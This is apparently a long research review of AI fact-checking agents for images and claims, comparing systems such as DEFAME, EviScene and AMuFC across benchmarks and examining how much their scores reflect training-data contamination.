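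Reverse image search often finds nothing, even when copies of the image exist. Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych (2024), in *"Image, Tell me your story!"*, ran Google's reverse image search on pictures that fact-checkers had already traced. The search led to readable pages with a full or partial match for only 66.2% of the pictures. The researchers attribute this to using a single engine, and note that human fact-checkers who find nothing try other engines or search with keywords.

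Each reverse image search engine has its own collection of web pages and its own way of matching pictures. A 2019 comparison by the research group Bellingcat, cited in a guide by Indicator, a website about digital investigations, found that Google, Bing, Yandex and TinEye had different strengths. If a second engine also missed a third of the pictures, and its misses were unrelated to Google's, the two together would miss about 11%. The real gain would be smaller because the engines cover many of the same pages. None of them can find a picture that has appeared only in private messages or on pages closed to search engines.

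How often reverse image search succeeds also depends on the kind of picture. In *Retrieval Augmented Verification for Zero-Shot Detection of Multimodal Disinformation* (2024), it returned results for about 70% of the news photographs in NewsCLIPpings. For Remiss, a collection of disinformation, it rarely returned anything beyond automatic guesses about what the picture showed. The researchers suspect that mainstream media had never published those pictures in the same form. Reverse image search may therefore help an agent much more in tests on news photographs than on disinformation.

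Reverse image search also struggles with stills from videos. In a test reported in *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), researchers looked up 16 frames from each video with Google Lens. The results included the original video in 26% of cases, whereas repeated text searches found it in up to 60%, despite examining far fewer candidates. Search engines index a video's title, description and cover image, but don't reliably index the frames inside it. The picture of fish on power lines came from a news video, which may be one reason DEFAME could not trace it.

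### Reference images and locations

Searching for images by text can help when a reverse image search finds nothing. For the edited photograph of Alice Weidel, an agent could search for her name and the party congress. But the results match the search terms and may not show the picture in the claim. DEFAME did not account for this with the picture of the officers' spouses' luncheon.

EviScene (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent that judges pictures without a caption, has a separate tool for comparing a picture with a reference image found by searching. A multimodal model first decides whether the two show the same subject or event, and whether they are copies of one photograph or different photographs. It then lists anything that someone has visibly added, removed or changed. The prompt tells it to ignore cropping, compression, lighting, watermarks and colour shifts unless they clearly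 alter the content.

This comparison could expose the shadow on Weidel's face if the agent had found the original. It cannot show which version came first, so the agent still needs a date or a reliable source. Small details can also disappear when a program shrinks the picture. Wang and colleagues limited training images to 262,144 pixels, equivalent to a 512-by-512 square, but EviScene can also crop a region and inspect it separately.

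An AI-generated picture has no original to compare it with. Dufour and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why fact-checks of manipulated images now show an unaltered version less often.

To estimate where a photograph was taken, DEFAME uses GeoCLIP, a 2023 program that matches a picture's appearance to places. The estimate might raise doubts about a photograph from Lahore that supposedly shows New York, but GeoCLIP does not date the photograph or identify buildings. It can also easily confuse neighbouring countries. Braun and colleagues describe a check in which GeoCLIP suggested Poland or the Czech Republic for a genuine photograph of Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, being moved into a car after he was shot in May 2024. DEFAME had also found reports from CNN, Vatican News and Al Jazeera, and rightly gave them more weight.

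### Whether forgery detectors help a fact-check

A detector learns from examples to tell ordinary photographs from edited or AI-generated pictures. Unlike a watermark reader, it relies on accidental traces such as odd textures or noise. These traces differ between generators, and social media platforms can destroy them by compressing the picture.

In *Fact or Fake?*, Sagar and colleagues tested whether such detectors help to verify claims. They used the test part of MMFakeBench and the validation part of DGM4, and compared five detectors, an agent that gathers evidence, and the same agent with a detector's output added. The detectors rely on different clues:

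- GRAMNet looks at texture;
- BNext-M looks at lighting and the structure of faces;
- NPR looks for local inconsistencies in image noise;
- FatFormer looks for artefacts across the whole picture;
- ProDet looks for irregular traces of camera processing and compression.

The agent runs a tree search like T2Agent's, with one branch for the text and one for the image. T2Agent's model grades its own reasoning, whereas Sagar and colleagues calculate half of this grade with a formula. It is the average of three numbers:

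- progress = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − L)), where L is the number of tool calls;
- variety = the number of different tools divided by L;
- non-repetition = 1 minus the share of calls, after the first, that repeat the previous tool.

If the agent makes four calls with three different tools, using one of them twice in a row, the three numbers are 0.88, 0.75 and 0.67, which average 0.77. If a language model then rates the coherence of the search at 0.8, the final grade is 0.78. The program multiplies this grade by a separate score for the strength of the evidence, and stops searching that branch once the product is high enough. The formula gives an agent a higher grade for using many different tools, even if a claim needs only one.

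Two models then debate the evidence, one trying to refute the claim and the other trying to support it. Their arguments count for less if they reuse evidence. A third model acts as judge. In the combined version, the program adds the detector's answer and confidence score to the evidence before the search, and passes them to the debaters and the judge.

The table gives accuracy, with F1 in brackets:

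| System | MMFakeBench | DGM4 |
|---|---|---|
| GRAMNet | 0.74 (0.47) | 0.46 (0.35) |
| BNext-M | 0.74 (0.53) | 0.46 (0.37) |
| NPR | 0.64 (0.52) | 0.45 (0.33) |
| FatFormer | 0.79 (0.53) | 0.46 (0.33) |
| ProDet | 0.26 (0.25) | 0.51 (0.49) |
| Agent with a detector | 0.76 (0.74) | 0.51 (0.51) |
| Agent | **0.82 (0.81)** | **0.55 (0.55)** |

Adding the detector made the agent worse on both collections. On MMFakeBench, the agent missed more fake items and rejected more real ones. Sagar and colleagues explain that most false items in this benchmark have a problem in the text or a mismatch between the text and the picture, so a detector often returns "real" when the claim is false.

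A detector's error can mislead an agent, as happened with a photograph in which someone had swapped a face using InfoSwap, a program that leaves few visible traces. The detector labelled the picture real with high confidence, and the agent then stopped examining it. The debate could not correct the mistake because both debaters cited the detector's answer, along with text evidence that was accurate. The judge concluded that the item was real.

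The detectors' scores are harder to interpret. In MMFakeBench, 70% of the items are fake. But if FatFormer's recall of 0.53 is an average over the two labels, as the other figures suggest, its accuracy of 0.79 is possible only if at least 77% of the items have the same label. Sagar and colleagues may have scored the detectors on whether the picture was fake instead of whether the whole item was, or used a different selection of items. The comparison between the agent and the detectors is therefore less reliable than the one between the two versions of the agent.

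Every system performed poorly on DGM4. FatFormer's scores suggest that it gave nearly the same answer every time. They also imply that always giving the opposite answer would have been right about 54% of the time, which is close to the agent's accuracy of 55%.

The paper doesn't name the agent's backbone or the added detector, so the results don't show that every detector would do harm. The problem may also lie in how the agent used the detector's score. An untrained agent hasn't learned how often a detector is wrong, so it may trust a high confidence score too much. Li and colleagues' trained agent did slightly worse without its image tools, which included three detectors.

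### Why "AI-generated" and "false" are different findings

As the cases of the Lahore photograph and the elderly couple in Paris showed, how someone made a picture does not settle whether the accompanying claim is true. A true or false claim can come with either kind of picture:

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine photograph | The Toronto photograph with the correct date | The Lahore photograph as a picture of 9/11 |
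| AI-generated picture | An openly labelled illustration of a documented event | An invented scene presented as a news photograph |

Proof that AI generated a picture refutes a post's claim that the picture is a photograph, but not necessarily the post's other claims.

Human fact-checkers also look for details that don't fit the supposed setting. In *MIC*, Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues (2026) mention an AI-generated picture of Muslims praying on a road in Abuja, which a fact-checker exposed using knowledge of Nigerian driving rules. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to find such details and explain what is wrong with them.

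The training and test data came from 4,406 captioned news photographs. GPT-Image-1.5 changed one detail in a copy of each. The nine types of change affect clothing, flags, gestures, signs, architecture, infrastructure, technology, brands and the natural environment. The trained model reached a macro-F1 of 0.95 when the inserted details had also appeared in training, and 0.90 when they had not. The best untrained model scored 0.64 and 0.63, respectively.

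These scores may partly reflect the model recognising edited pixels, because in the main test all the pictures that conflict with their captions are AI-edited and the rest are untouched photographs. The model did noticeably worse on pictures from a different generator, FLUX.2, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that it may have adapted to the first generator's style. But it also did worse when they removed the caption, so it did not rely on the pixels alone.

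MIC has no search tool, so it can only use what the model learned about a country or event in training. Its explanations were weaker for news from 2026. Zeng and colleagues propose, as a next step, an agent that could look up the uniform or road sign in question.

### When images are useful as evidence

An agent can find pictures as well as text during a search, and it may seem safest to give the model everything. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* tests this on 2,442 claims from MOCHEG. The claims are text only, so the images are possible evidence and not part of the claim. All the models received the text evidence that professional fact-checkers had used, and the researchers varied the image:

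| Accuracy | Text only | With the fact-checkers' image | With an image found by search | Best choice for each claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.9% | 50.6% | 49.0% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.2-V-11B | 49.6% | 46.2% | 41.2% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 63.5% | 63.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 62.7% | 62.0% | 59.6% | 69.2% |

Images lowered the accuracy of all four models, though the fact-checkers' own images changed accuracy by less than one point for three of them. Images found by search lowered accuracy more, especially for Llama-3.2-V.

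The last column counts a claim as correct if any of the three inputs led to the right verdict. The researchers take it as a sign of how much a system could gain by choosing well among them. But each model gets three chances, so this number would be higher than the others even if the images only changed the answers at random. A real system would also have to choose an answer without knowing which one is right.

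To find out when images help, two annotators examined 112 claims from another part of MOCHEG. Adding an image had corrected GPT-4o's verdict on 51 of them and made a correct verdict wrong on the other 61. The annotators considered the image necessary for only 32. One of these claims describes a scene in *The Simpsons* in which a character announces that he has cancelled a trip to the Bahamas while he is there, which a still from the episode can show. Most of the other images repeated information in the text or were irrelevant, such as a portrait of someone involved. Necessary images were more common among the claims where the image had helped.

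These findings led the researchers to build AMuFC, which consists of an Analyzer and a Verifier. The Analyzer writes a short assessment of whether the image adds anything important to the text, and the Verifier considers this assessment when choosing a verdict.

The researchers trained the Analyzer on assessments written by GPT-4o. They trained the Verifier only to give the right verdict, without showing it any assessments. They also tested other ways to use the Analyzer's decision:

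| Accuracy on MOCHEG | Fact-checkers' evidence | Evidence found by search |
|---|---|---|
| AMuFC | **61.2%** | **54.6%** |
| Verifier receives only "yes" or "no" | 59.9% | 51.7% |
| One model does both tasks | 57.7% | 53.1% |
| Program removes unnecessary images | 57.4% | 49.2% |
| No Analyzer | 56.3% | 47.7% |

The Analyzer clearly helped, but perhaps not mainly by judging images. Removing irrelevant images added only 1.1 to 1.5 points, while the written assessment added 4.9 to 6.9. If irrelevant images were the main problem, removing them should have brought most of the improvement. The assessment often discusses how the evidence bears on the claim, so the Verifier may benefit from a second reading of the evidence as well as from advice about the image.

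The Analyzer is also only moderately good at deciding whether an image is necessary. It matched the annotators' labels on 76.8% of the 112 claims, six claims more than always answering "unnecessary" would have matched (71.4%). A correct assessment doesn't guarantee the right verdict. For the false claim that students no longer say the Pledge of Allegiance in schools, the Analyzer correctly identified the text as sufficient and the image as adding nothing, but the Verifier returned "not enough information".

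AMuFC also did better than its Verifier alone on financial claims and on 621 PolitiFact claims from January 2024 to September 2025. On the PolitiFact claims, it reached 66.2% accuracy with Llama 4 Scout as the Verifier, compared with 47.8% for DEFAME with the same model and evidence. The macro-F1 scores were closer, at 0.34 and 0.31, so AMuFC's lead in accuracy probably comes mostly from claims with the more common verdicts. Adding the Analyzer increased the time per claim on MOCHEG from 0.11 to 1.53 seconds.

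### Checking a picture that has no caption

People sometimes share a picture without saying what it shows, so an agent has no statement to check. EviScene has to identify the situation the picture presents, then find out whether it has factual support and answer "supported" or "refuted". The answer doesn't depend on how the picture was made, and the prompt tells the model not to call a picture false because of distorted fingers or other signs of AI generation.

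Wang and colleagues tested it on EviLens, their collection of 10,174 images:

| Source | Label | Images |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated pictures of documented situations | Supported | 2,073 |
| Web images confirmed by a source | Supported | 1,041 |
| AI-generated pictures with one detail of a real situation changed | Refuted | 3,106 |
| AI-generated pictures of invented events with real people or organisations | Refuted | 3,067 |
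| Images from fact-checking websites | Refuted | 887 |

The refuted images contain twelve types of error, including invented meetings, altered numbers, wrong locations and fake social media posts. Two experts reviewed each image and its evidence, and a third settled disagreements.

EviScene can take up to 24 actions for each picture. Before each action, the model writes down what the last result established, which question is still open and what it will do next. It can read text in the picture, crop and inspect a region, count objects, search the web with words or the picture, open pages and compare reference images. The program blocks fact-checking websites.

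Agents often have difficulty because a search finds something related but not quite the same. For a picture of a museum opening, an article about the museum is not enough, because the agent has to find out whether the museum had opened or was still under construction. According to the prompt, search results are unverified candidates, and a search without results doesn't prove a picture false.

#### How the training works

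Wang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate 4,872 investigations by Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model from the same family. They gave tool choices and the final report twice as much weight as the reasoning in between.

The second stage teaches the model to correct its own mistakes:

1. The model investigates new pictures from the training set.
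2. Gemini 3.7 Flash finds the earliest mistake that the model could have recovered from, such as confusing two events.
3. Gemini writes a hint about what to check, without giving away the answer or the exact search to run.
4. A frozen copy of the model continues from that point with the hint.
5. If it corrects the mistake and reaches a correct, well-supported verdict, the program trains the model to make the same decision without the hint.

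For each word or part of a word in that decision, training reduces the quantity

−Σ q(v) × log p(v)

Here q(v) is the probability the frozen copy gives the next piece of text v when it has the hint, and p(v) is the probability the model in training gives v without the hint. The sum covers the copy's 20 most likely options. The quantity is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match, so the model learns to act as if it had received the hint. The training also includes good decisions from successful investigations so the model doesn't unlearn them.

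#### What the agent gained

The test set has 1,527 images, of which 377 are supported and 1,150 refuted. Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, and also how often a system gave both the right verdict and sufficient reasons for it:

| Model | Balanced accuracy without tools | Balanced accuracy as agent | Right verdict and sufficient reasons, without tools | Right verdict and sufficient reasons, as agent |
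|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 78.1% | 3.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.6% | **81.6%** | 9.1% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.6% | 62.4% | 5.6% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.7% | 71.7% | 6.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 65.7% | 72.3% | 1.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after both stages | Not reported | 79.1% | Not reported | **52.3%** |

The tools improved the reasons far more than the verdicts, partly because a model that cannot look anything up can hardly provide the evidence that the second measure requires. Even the trained agent did not give sufficient reasons for about a third of its correct verdicts. Gemini 3.7 Flash graded the reasons, but it had also helped train this agent and was one of the competing models, so a check by human graders would make the ranking more convincing.

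Training changed which mistakes the small model made. As an untrained agent, it recognised 93.5% of the refuted images but only 51.2% of the supported ones; after training, it recognised 78.0% and 80.1%. Its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 78.5% because most of the test images are refuted, and its macro-F1 hardly changed. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful it is to reject a true picture. A clearer improvement is that the share of its answers that were both correct and well supported rose from 42.9% to 52.3%.

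Imitation produced nearly all of the gain in balanced accuracy, bringing it to 78.8%. The second stage raised balanced accuracy by another 0.2 points and the share of correct and well-supported answers by 1.8 points.

The agent needed text as well as images, even when the image it was checking had no caption. Its balanced accuracy fell from 79.1% to 74.4% without web search, to 74.5% without either kind of image search, and to 76.6% when it could neither open pages nor compare reference images. Web search mattered most for the reasons the agent gave. Without it, only 35.9% of the answers were both correct and well supported.

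EviScene did more than recognise AI-generated pictures. Its balanced accuracy was 76.8% on the part of the test where all the images, both supported and refuted, were AI-generated, almost the same as its 77.2% on web images. It also worked on pictures from two generators that Wang and colleagues had not used for the training images, although its balanced accuracy was only 69.7% for one of them, Seedream 5.0 Lite.

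The constructed errors are spread almost evenly over the twelve types, which is unlikely to match what people share online. A picture without a caption may also contain no definite claim. The Lahore photograph, for example, is not misleading on its own.

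## How accurate are the agents, and how much is memory?

Braun and colleagues tested DEFAME on four sets of claims, most of which come from published fact-checks. Only two of the sets have images in the claims:

| Benchmark | Images in the claims | Period | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERITE | All claims | January 2001 to January 2023 | True, miscaptioned, out of context |
| MOCHEG | None | Up to May 2022 | Supported, refuted, not enough information |
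| AVeriTeC | None | Up to December 2021 | Supported, refuted, not enough evidence, conflicting or cherry-picked |
| ClaimReview2024+ | 140 of 300 | November 2023 to January 2025 | Supported, refuted, misleading, not enough information |

MOCHEG's pictures are evidence and not part of the claims. In VERITE, about a third of the claims are true. The rest are either miscaptioned, with an altered caption, or out of context, with an unrelated picture.

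Braun and colleagues compared DEFAME with GPT-4o on its own, which could not search. They asked GPT-4o either for a verdict straight away or for step-by-step reasoning first. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, step by step | DEFAME with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERITE, true or false | 78.7% | 80.0% | **83.9%** |
| MOCHEG | 53.7% | 49.7% | **59.2%** |
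| AVeriTeC | 62.1% | 61.0% | **70.5%** |
| ClaimReview2024+ | 35.2% | 31.4% | **69.7%** |

On the three older benchmarks, DEFAME scored 5 to 8 points higher than GPT-4o answering directly. GPT-4o alone did not do well on AVeriTeC. Because 305 of the 500 claims in that benchmark are refuted, always answering "refuted" would score 61.0%, the same as GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning. On VERITE, always answering "false" would score about 66%, and both GPT-4o and DEFAME did clearly better.

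A specialised classifier from 2024 called AITR beat DEFAME on one part of VERITE:

| Accuracy on VERITE | AITR | GPT-4o | DEFAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or out of context | **82.7%** | 70.4% | 78.4% |
| True or miscaptioned | 51.8% | 72.0% | **83.3%** |

AITR probably did well in the first row because an unrelated picture often doesn't match its caption, and a classifier can detect that without looking anything up. AITR did little better than guessing on altered captions, which can still fit their pictures, as with the Lahore photograph.

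Braun and colleagues emphasise that DEFAME beat the best earlier system on VERITE's true-or-false task by 25.9 points. That system, AITR, had an accuracy of 58.0%, which is worse than always answering "false". DEFAME's 5.2-point lead over GPT-4o is therefore a better measure of what the agent adds.

The results also depend on the underlying model. With GPT-4o mini, DEFAME scored 67.1% on VERITE and 47.7% on ClaimReview2024+, but it reached 68.8% on AVeriTeC, less than two points below the version with GPT-4o. AVeriTeC is probably easier for a small model because its claims contain no images and the agent searches a supplied collection that includes the necessary evidence.

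### Why the gap is largest on newer claims

On ClaimReview2024+, the agent beat GPT-4o by 34.5 points. The fact-checks in this set all appeared after October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ends. The claims in the other three benchmarks are older, so GPT-4o's training data probably included many of them, along with the fact-checkers' verdicts.

Without search, GPT-4o often answered that it did not have enough information about the newer claims. This was reasonable for a model that could not look anything up, but it was usually marked wrong because only 21 of the 300 claims have that label. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 43.0%, more than GPT-4o's 35.2%. Part of the gap therefore comes from how the benchmark scores "not enough information" answers. VERITE has no such label, so GPT-4o had to guess, and some of its guesses would have been right.

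DEFAME did about as well on ClaimReview2024+ as on AVeriTeC. Braun and colleagues take this as a sign that searching makes up for what its backbone model doesn't know. The comparison is only approximate because the two datasets have different labels and proportions of false claims, and only one includes images.

Another result suggests that memory mattered on the older benchmarks. When Braun and colleagues removed web search from DEFAME, its accuracy on MOCHEG fell to 42.0%, below the 53.7% that GPT-4o reached with no tools. Because DEFAME's prompts restrict the model to the recorded evidence, the model may have declined to give verdicts on claims it could have judged from memory.

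The 69.7% score calls for some caution. With 300 claims, the margin of error is about five points either way. The score also covers text and image claims together, so DEFAME's accuracy on the 140 claims with images could be higher or lower. Braun and colleagues note that some of the claims may concern pre-cutoff events that fact-checkers took up again later.

The search may also have been easier than intended. If a claim had no date, Braun and colleagues used the date of the fact-check. The search tools could then return anything published while the claim was spreading, possibly including another organisation's fact-check from a website that DEFAME did not block.

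*XFacta* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct comparison by testing the same model in the same way on old and new claims. The dataset contains 2,400 X posts with images, published between January 2024 and April 2025. Half are real news posts from CNN, Fox News, the Guardian and the BBC. The other half are posts that BBC journalists or X's Community Notes had identified as false. The researchers chose real posts whose topics and pictures resembled those of the false ones, so that a model could not easily tell them apart by subject.

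GPT-4o received samples from XFacta and three older collections, first without evidence and then with the results of two searches. One search used the post's text, and the other used the picture to find web pages that contained it.

| Accuracy of GPT-4o | Without evidence | With evidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snopes+Reuters (2019) | 91.9% | 96.7% | 4.8 points |
| NewsCLIPpings (2021) | 80.7% | 89.5% | 8.8 points |
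| VERITE | 80.1% | 91.9% | 11.8 points |
| XFacta | 70.5% | 89.5% | 19.0 points |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o could rely on memory for the older collections. This is plausible, especially for Snopes+Reuters, where it judged 92% of the claims correctly without looking anything up. But the collections also differ in difficulty and in how their creators made the false examples, so the differences in the last column don't measure memory alone.

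The XFacta result also looks different when split into real and false posts:

| GPT-4o on XFacta | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Real posts it got right | 51% | 98% |
| False posts it got right | 90% | 81% |

Without evidence, GPT-4o called about half the real posts false, apparently because it tended to reject news it could not confirm. Searching corrected almost all these mistakes, but it also made the model accept more false posts. In a separate test, when the researchers gave it only the text search results, its accuracy on out-of-context images fell from 93.8% to 77.1%. Searching for the text of such a post can seem to confirm it, as with the misused Toronto photograph.

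The best version of Xiao and colleagues' system had GPT-4o analyse the results of each search separately and then combine the findings. It classified 88.8% of the 2,160 test posts correctly. LEMMA and MMD-Agent, also using GPT-4o, scored 77.3% and 68.2%, though the MMD-Agent figure leaves out 284 posts for which its answer was unclear. Four detectors that other researchers had trained on older collections scored between 52% and 57%, where guessing would have scored 50%.

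This system always runs the same searches, so it is simpler than an agent like DEFAME. Its 88.8% doesn't show that it is better, because XFacta has only two labels and its true claims are easier to confirm. They come from outlets like CNN and the BBC, and other outlets usually report the same stories. A true post by an ordinary user may be much harder to confirm.

### Measuring what a model already knows

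XFacta and ClaimReview2024+ both use dates to exclude claims that were in a model's training data. But a new claim can concern old facts, so *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures contamination claim by claim. It counts a claim as contaminated for a particular model if the model's memory already contains enough of the evidence that human fact-checkers used, even if the fact-check itself was not in the training data.

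Their method has four steps:

1. The model receives the claim and writes a fact-checking article from memory.
2. GPT-4o mini extracts the statements of evidence from this article and from the professional fact-check of the same claim.
3. A program pairs the statements in the two lists so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It can use each statement only once.
4. The program divides this total by the number of statements from the professional fact-check.

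The contamination score is therefore

s = (1/n) × max Σ f(a, b)

In this formula, n is the number of statements from the professional fact-check, and f(a, b) is the similarity between statement a from the model's article and statement b from the professional one. The sum covers all the pairs, and "max" means the program uses the pairing with the highest sum. Suppose the professional fact-check contains four statements, and the model's article has three that match them with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The score is 2.4 / 4 = 0.6. The fourth statement has no match and adds nothing to the sum, so the score falls when the model leaves out evidence.

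He and colleagues measured similarity in three ways. METEOR, a standard measure, compares the wording of two statements, and the researchers took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of contamination. The other two measures use small models from Google and Alibaba that turn each statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For these, the threshold was 0.6. In their main results, the researchers counted a claim as contaminated only if it reached all three thresholds.

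He and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.6 using 180 claims judged by two annotators with expertise in journalism or fact-checking. The annotators agreed with each other on 97.8% of the claims. The automatic labels matched their judgements on 75.6% of the claims with one model and 82.2% with the other. These match rates are probably a little too high, because they come from the same claims used to choose the threshold. How good they are also depends on the share of claims the annotators considered contaminated. If that was one in five, a program that never flagged anything would have matched them 80% of the time.

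#### New claims about old facts

He and colleagues applied the method to 901 English claims from the last three months of 2025. The latest known cutoff among the six models they tested was August 2025, for GPT-5.2. Even so, between 17.1% and 29.3% of the claims were contaminated, depending on the model.

Their examples show how this can happen. One claim, from December 2025, was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. This had happened in Scarborough in 2022, when the BBC reported it. Another claim, from November 2025, was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. The claim was new, but a model could reject it by combining two older facts, that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30.

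The exact percentages are less certain than the examples. GPT-5.2 had the lowest share of contaminated claims, although its training data was the most recent of the four models with a known cutoff. GPT-4o mini, whose knowledge ends almost two years earlier, had a share of 23.0%. If the method measured only knowledge, the newer model would be expected to have the higher share. Some models may score higher because their articles are written more like professional fact-checks. A longer article can also score higher, because it contains more statements that could match and the formula doesn't penalize wrong ones.

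The scores for meaning were also fairly high for all claims. The models averaged between 0.62 and 0.67 on the AVeriTeC claims in this test, which date from 2020 or earlier, and between 0.53 and 0.60 on the new claims. Two statements about the same claim probably resemble each other even if one is invented. Still, every model scored higher on the old claims on all three measures, so AVeriTeC is almost certainly more contaminated.

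Researchers still use AVeriTeC. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (October 2026), a paper on giving agents written instructions based on human fact-checkers' methods, uses 491 AVeriTeC claims as its main test and DEFAME as the main system for comparison.

#### How much contamination raises the scores

He and colleagues then ran DEFAME with each of the six models as the backbone and compared its macro-F1 on contaminated claims with its macro-F1 on the rest:

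| Backbone | Knowledge cutoff | Contaminated claims | Macro-F1 on these | Macro-F1 on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 17.1% | 0.577 | 0.528 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | January 2025 | 20.1% | 0.612 | 0.499 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Unknown | 20.3% | 0.548 | 0.526 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | January 2025 | 22.9% | 0.611 | 0.525 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | 23.0% | 0.564 | 0.468 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Unknown | 29.3% | 0.575 | 0.472 |

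Every backbone did worse on the uncontaminated claims. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest drop, at 11.34 points (hundredths of macro-F1). It ranked first of the six on the contaminated claims but fourth on the uncontaminated ones. The drops for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were small enough to be due to chance.

He and colleagues attribute the drops to contamination. They checked that the two groups of claims were similar in topic and style, and both groups come from the same three months, which rules out many other explanations. But contaminated claims may be easier to check even for an agent with no memorized facts. Facts that a model has learned, such as the age requirement for senators, tend to appear on many websites, so a search will find them quickly, while a local event from the previous week may have only one report.

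The agents' search behaviour fits both explanations. With Qwen3.5, DEFAME switched to a different aspect of the topic between searches 1.24 times per uncontaminated claim, compared with 0.89 times per contaminated claim. With Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures were 1.54 and 1.22. He and colleagues believe that memory helps an agent choose the right search words immediately. The agent could also have switched less often on contaminated claims because its first search had already found the answer.

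#### What is left without the contaminated claims

For their strictest test, He and colleagues kept only the claims that had stayed below all three thresholds for all six models. Only 154 of the 901 claims remained. Of these, 105 were refuted, 19 were supported and 30 had the label "not enough evidence". The last row of the table is a calculation for a program that always answers "refuted":

| Backbone of DEFAME | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
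|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.2% | **0.56** |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.0% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 59.1% | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.6% | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 62.3% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.4% | 0.39 |
| Always "refuted" | **68.2%** | 0.27 |

No backbone reached a macro-F1 of 0.56 before rounding, and all of them were less accurate than the program that always answers "refuted". That program has an F1 of 0.81 for refuted claims and zero for the other two verdicts, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.27. All six agents therefore recognised some of the supported and undecided claims, but they made more mistakes on the refuted ones than the program did.

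The ranking of the models is unreliable. With 154 claims, the margin of error for accuracy is about eight percentage points either way. The 19 supported claims count for a third of macro-F1, so a few different answers could change the order. DeepSeek-V3.2's lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to show that DeepSeek is the better fact-checker.

These results also may not apply well to claims with images. He and colleagues describe their test as multimodal, but they report collecting only the text of the 901 claims, and the prompts they publish contain no images. They removed claims whose wording gave away the verdict, such as those beginning "a manipulated image", which probably excluded some claims about pictures. DEFAME could search for images as evidence, but the paper doesn't mention reverse image search among its tools, and it would have had little use without a picture in the claim. They note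 that an earlier review found that 28.7% of AVeriTeC's claims contained images or other media, or required reasoning about them. That supports calling the subject matter multimodal, but the systems still received text. The results are therefore best read as a test of how agents check new text claims.

### A benchmark with new claims every quarter

VeriTaS includes the images and videos. Rothermel and colleagues add 1,000 claims every three months and plan to continue until at least the end of 2028. They recommend comparing systems only on the newest quarter's claims, because models will eventually be trained on the older ones.

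Half the claims in each quarter are true. Fact-checkers publish few true claims, so the researchers produced most of these by having GPT-5.2 or Gemini correct the text of false ones while keeping the image. A group of four language models read each professional fact-check and assigned the claim a score from −1 to +1. When people scored 204 claims themselves, they agreed with the models on whether the claim was true, false or undecided in 97.5% of cases.

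VeriTaS uses mean squared error as its main measure. For each claim, the program subtracts the correct score from the system's score and squares the difference, then averages the results. Suppose the correct score is −1, meaning clearly false:

| System's score | Squared error |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0 |
| −2/3 | 0.11 |
| 0 (undecided) | 1 |
| +1 | 4 |

A system that always answers "undecided" has an error of about 1, and a confident wrong answer adds four times as much error as an "undecided" one. This scoring avoids the problem that ClaimReview2024+ had with GPT-4o's cautious answers. Rothermel and colleagues consider an error of 0.1 or less acceptable.

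They tested eight models on claims from the first quarter of 2026, after the knowledge cutoff of every model. In one version, the models answered from memory. In the other, they could run up to five web searches per claim. Lower errors are better:

| Model | Error without search | Error with search | Error with search, image claims | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.453 | **0.183** | **0.134** | 89.6% |
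| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.632 | 0.275 | 0.250 | **90.5%** |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.887 | 0.318 | 0.263 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.701 | 0.353 | 0.271 | 77.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.675 | 0.360 | 0.328 | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.636 | 0.388 | 0.335 | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.826 | 0.841 | 1.141 | 59.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.943 | 0.863 | 0.934 | 50.2% |

Searching helped the newer models a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error, as if it had completely reversed one verdict in 22 and got the rest exactly right. It did even better on claims with images, although the search tool accepted only text. Gemini 3 Flash had slightly higher accuracy but a larger error, because its wrong answers were further from the correct scores.

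GPT-4o is a useful contrast because many of the published agents use it. With search, its accuracy rose from 45.3% to 59.6%, but its error did not fall. Search evidently led it to give definite verdicts more often, and some of the new ones were badly wrong. On image claims, its error was higher than if it had always answered "undecided".

#### DEFAME with newer models

Rothermel and colleagues also tested DEFAME with three of these models as the backbone. It did worse than the same model with the simple search tool each time:

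| Backbone | Simple search | DEFAME | Simple search, image claims | DEFAME, image claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.183 | 0.282 | 0.134 | 0.157 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.275 | 0.450 | 0.250 | 0.318 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.360 | 0.465 | 0.328 | 0.344 |

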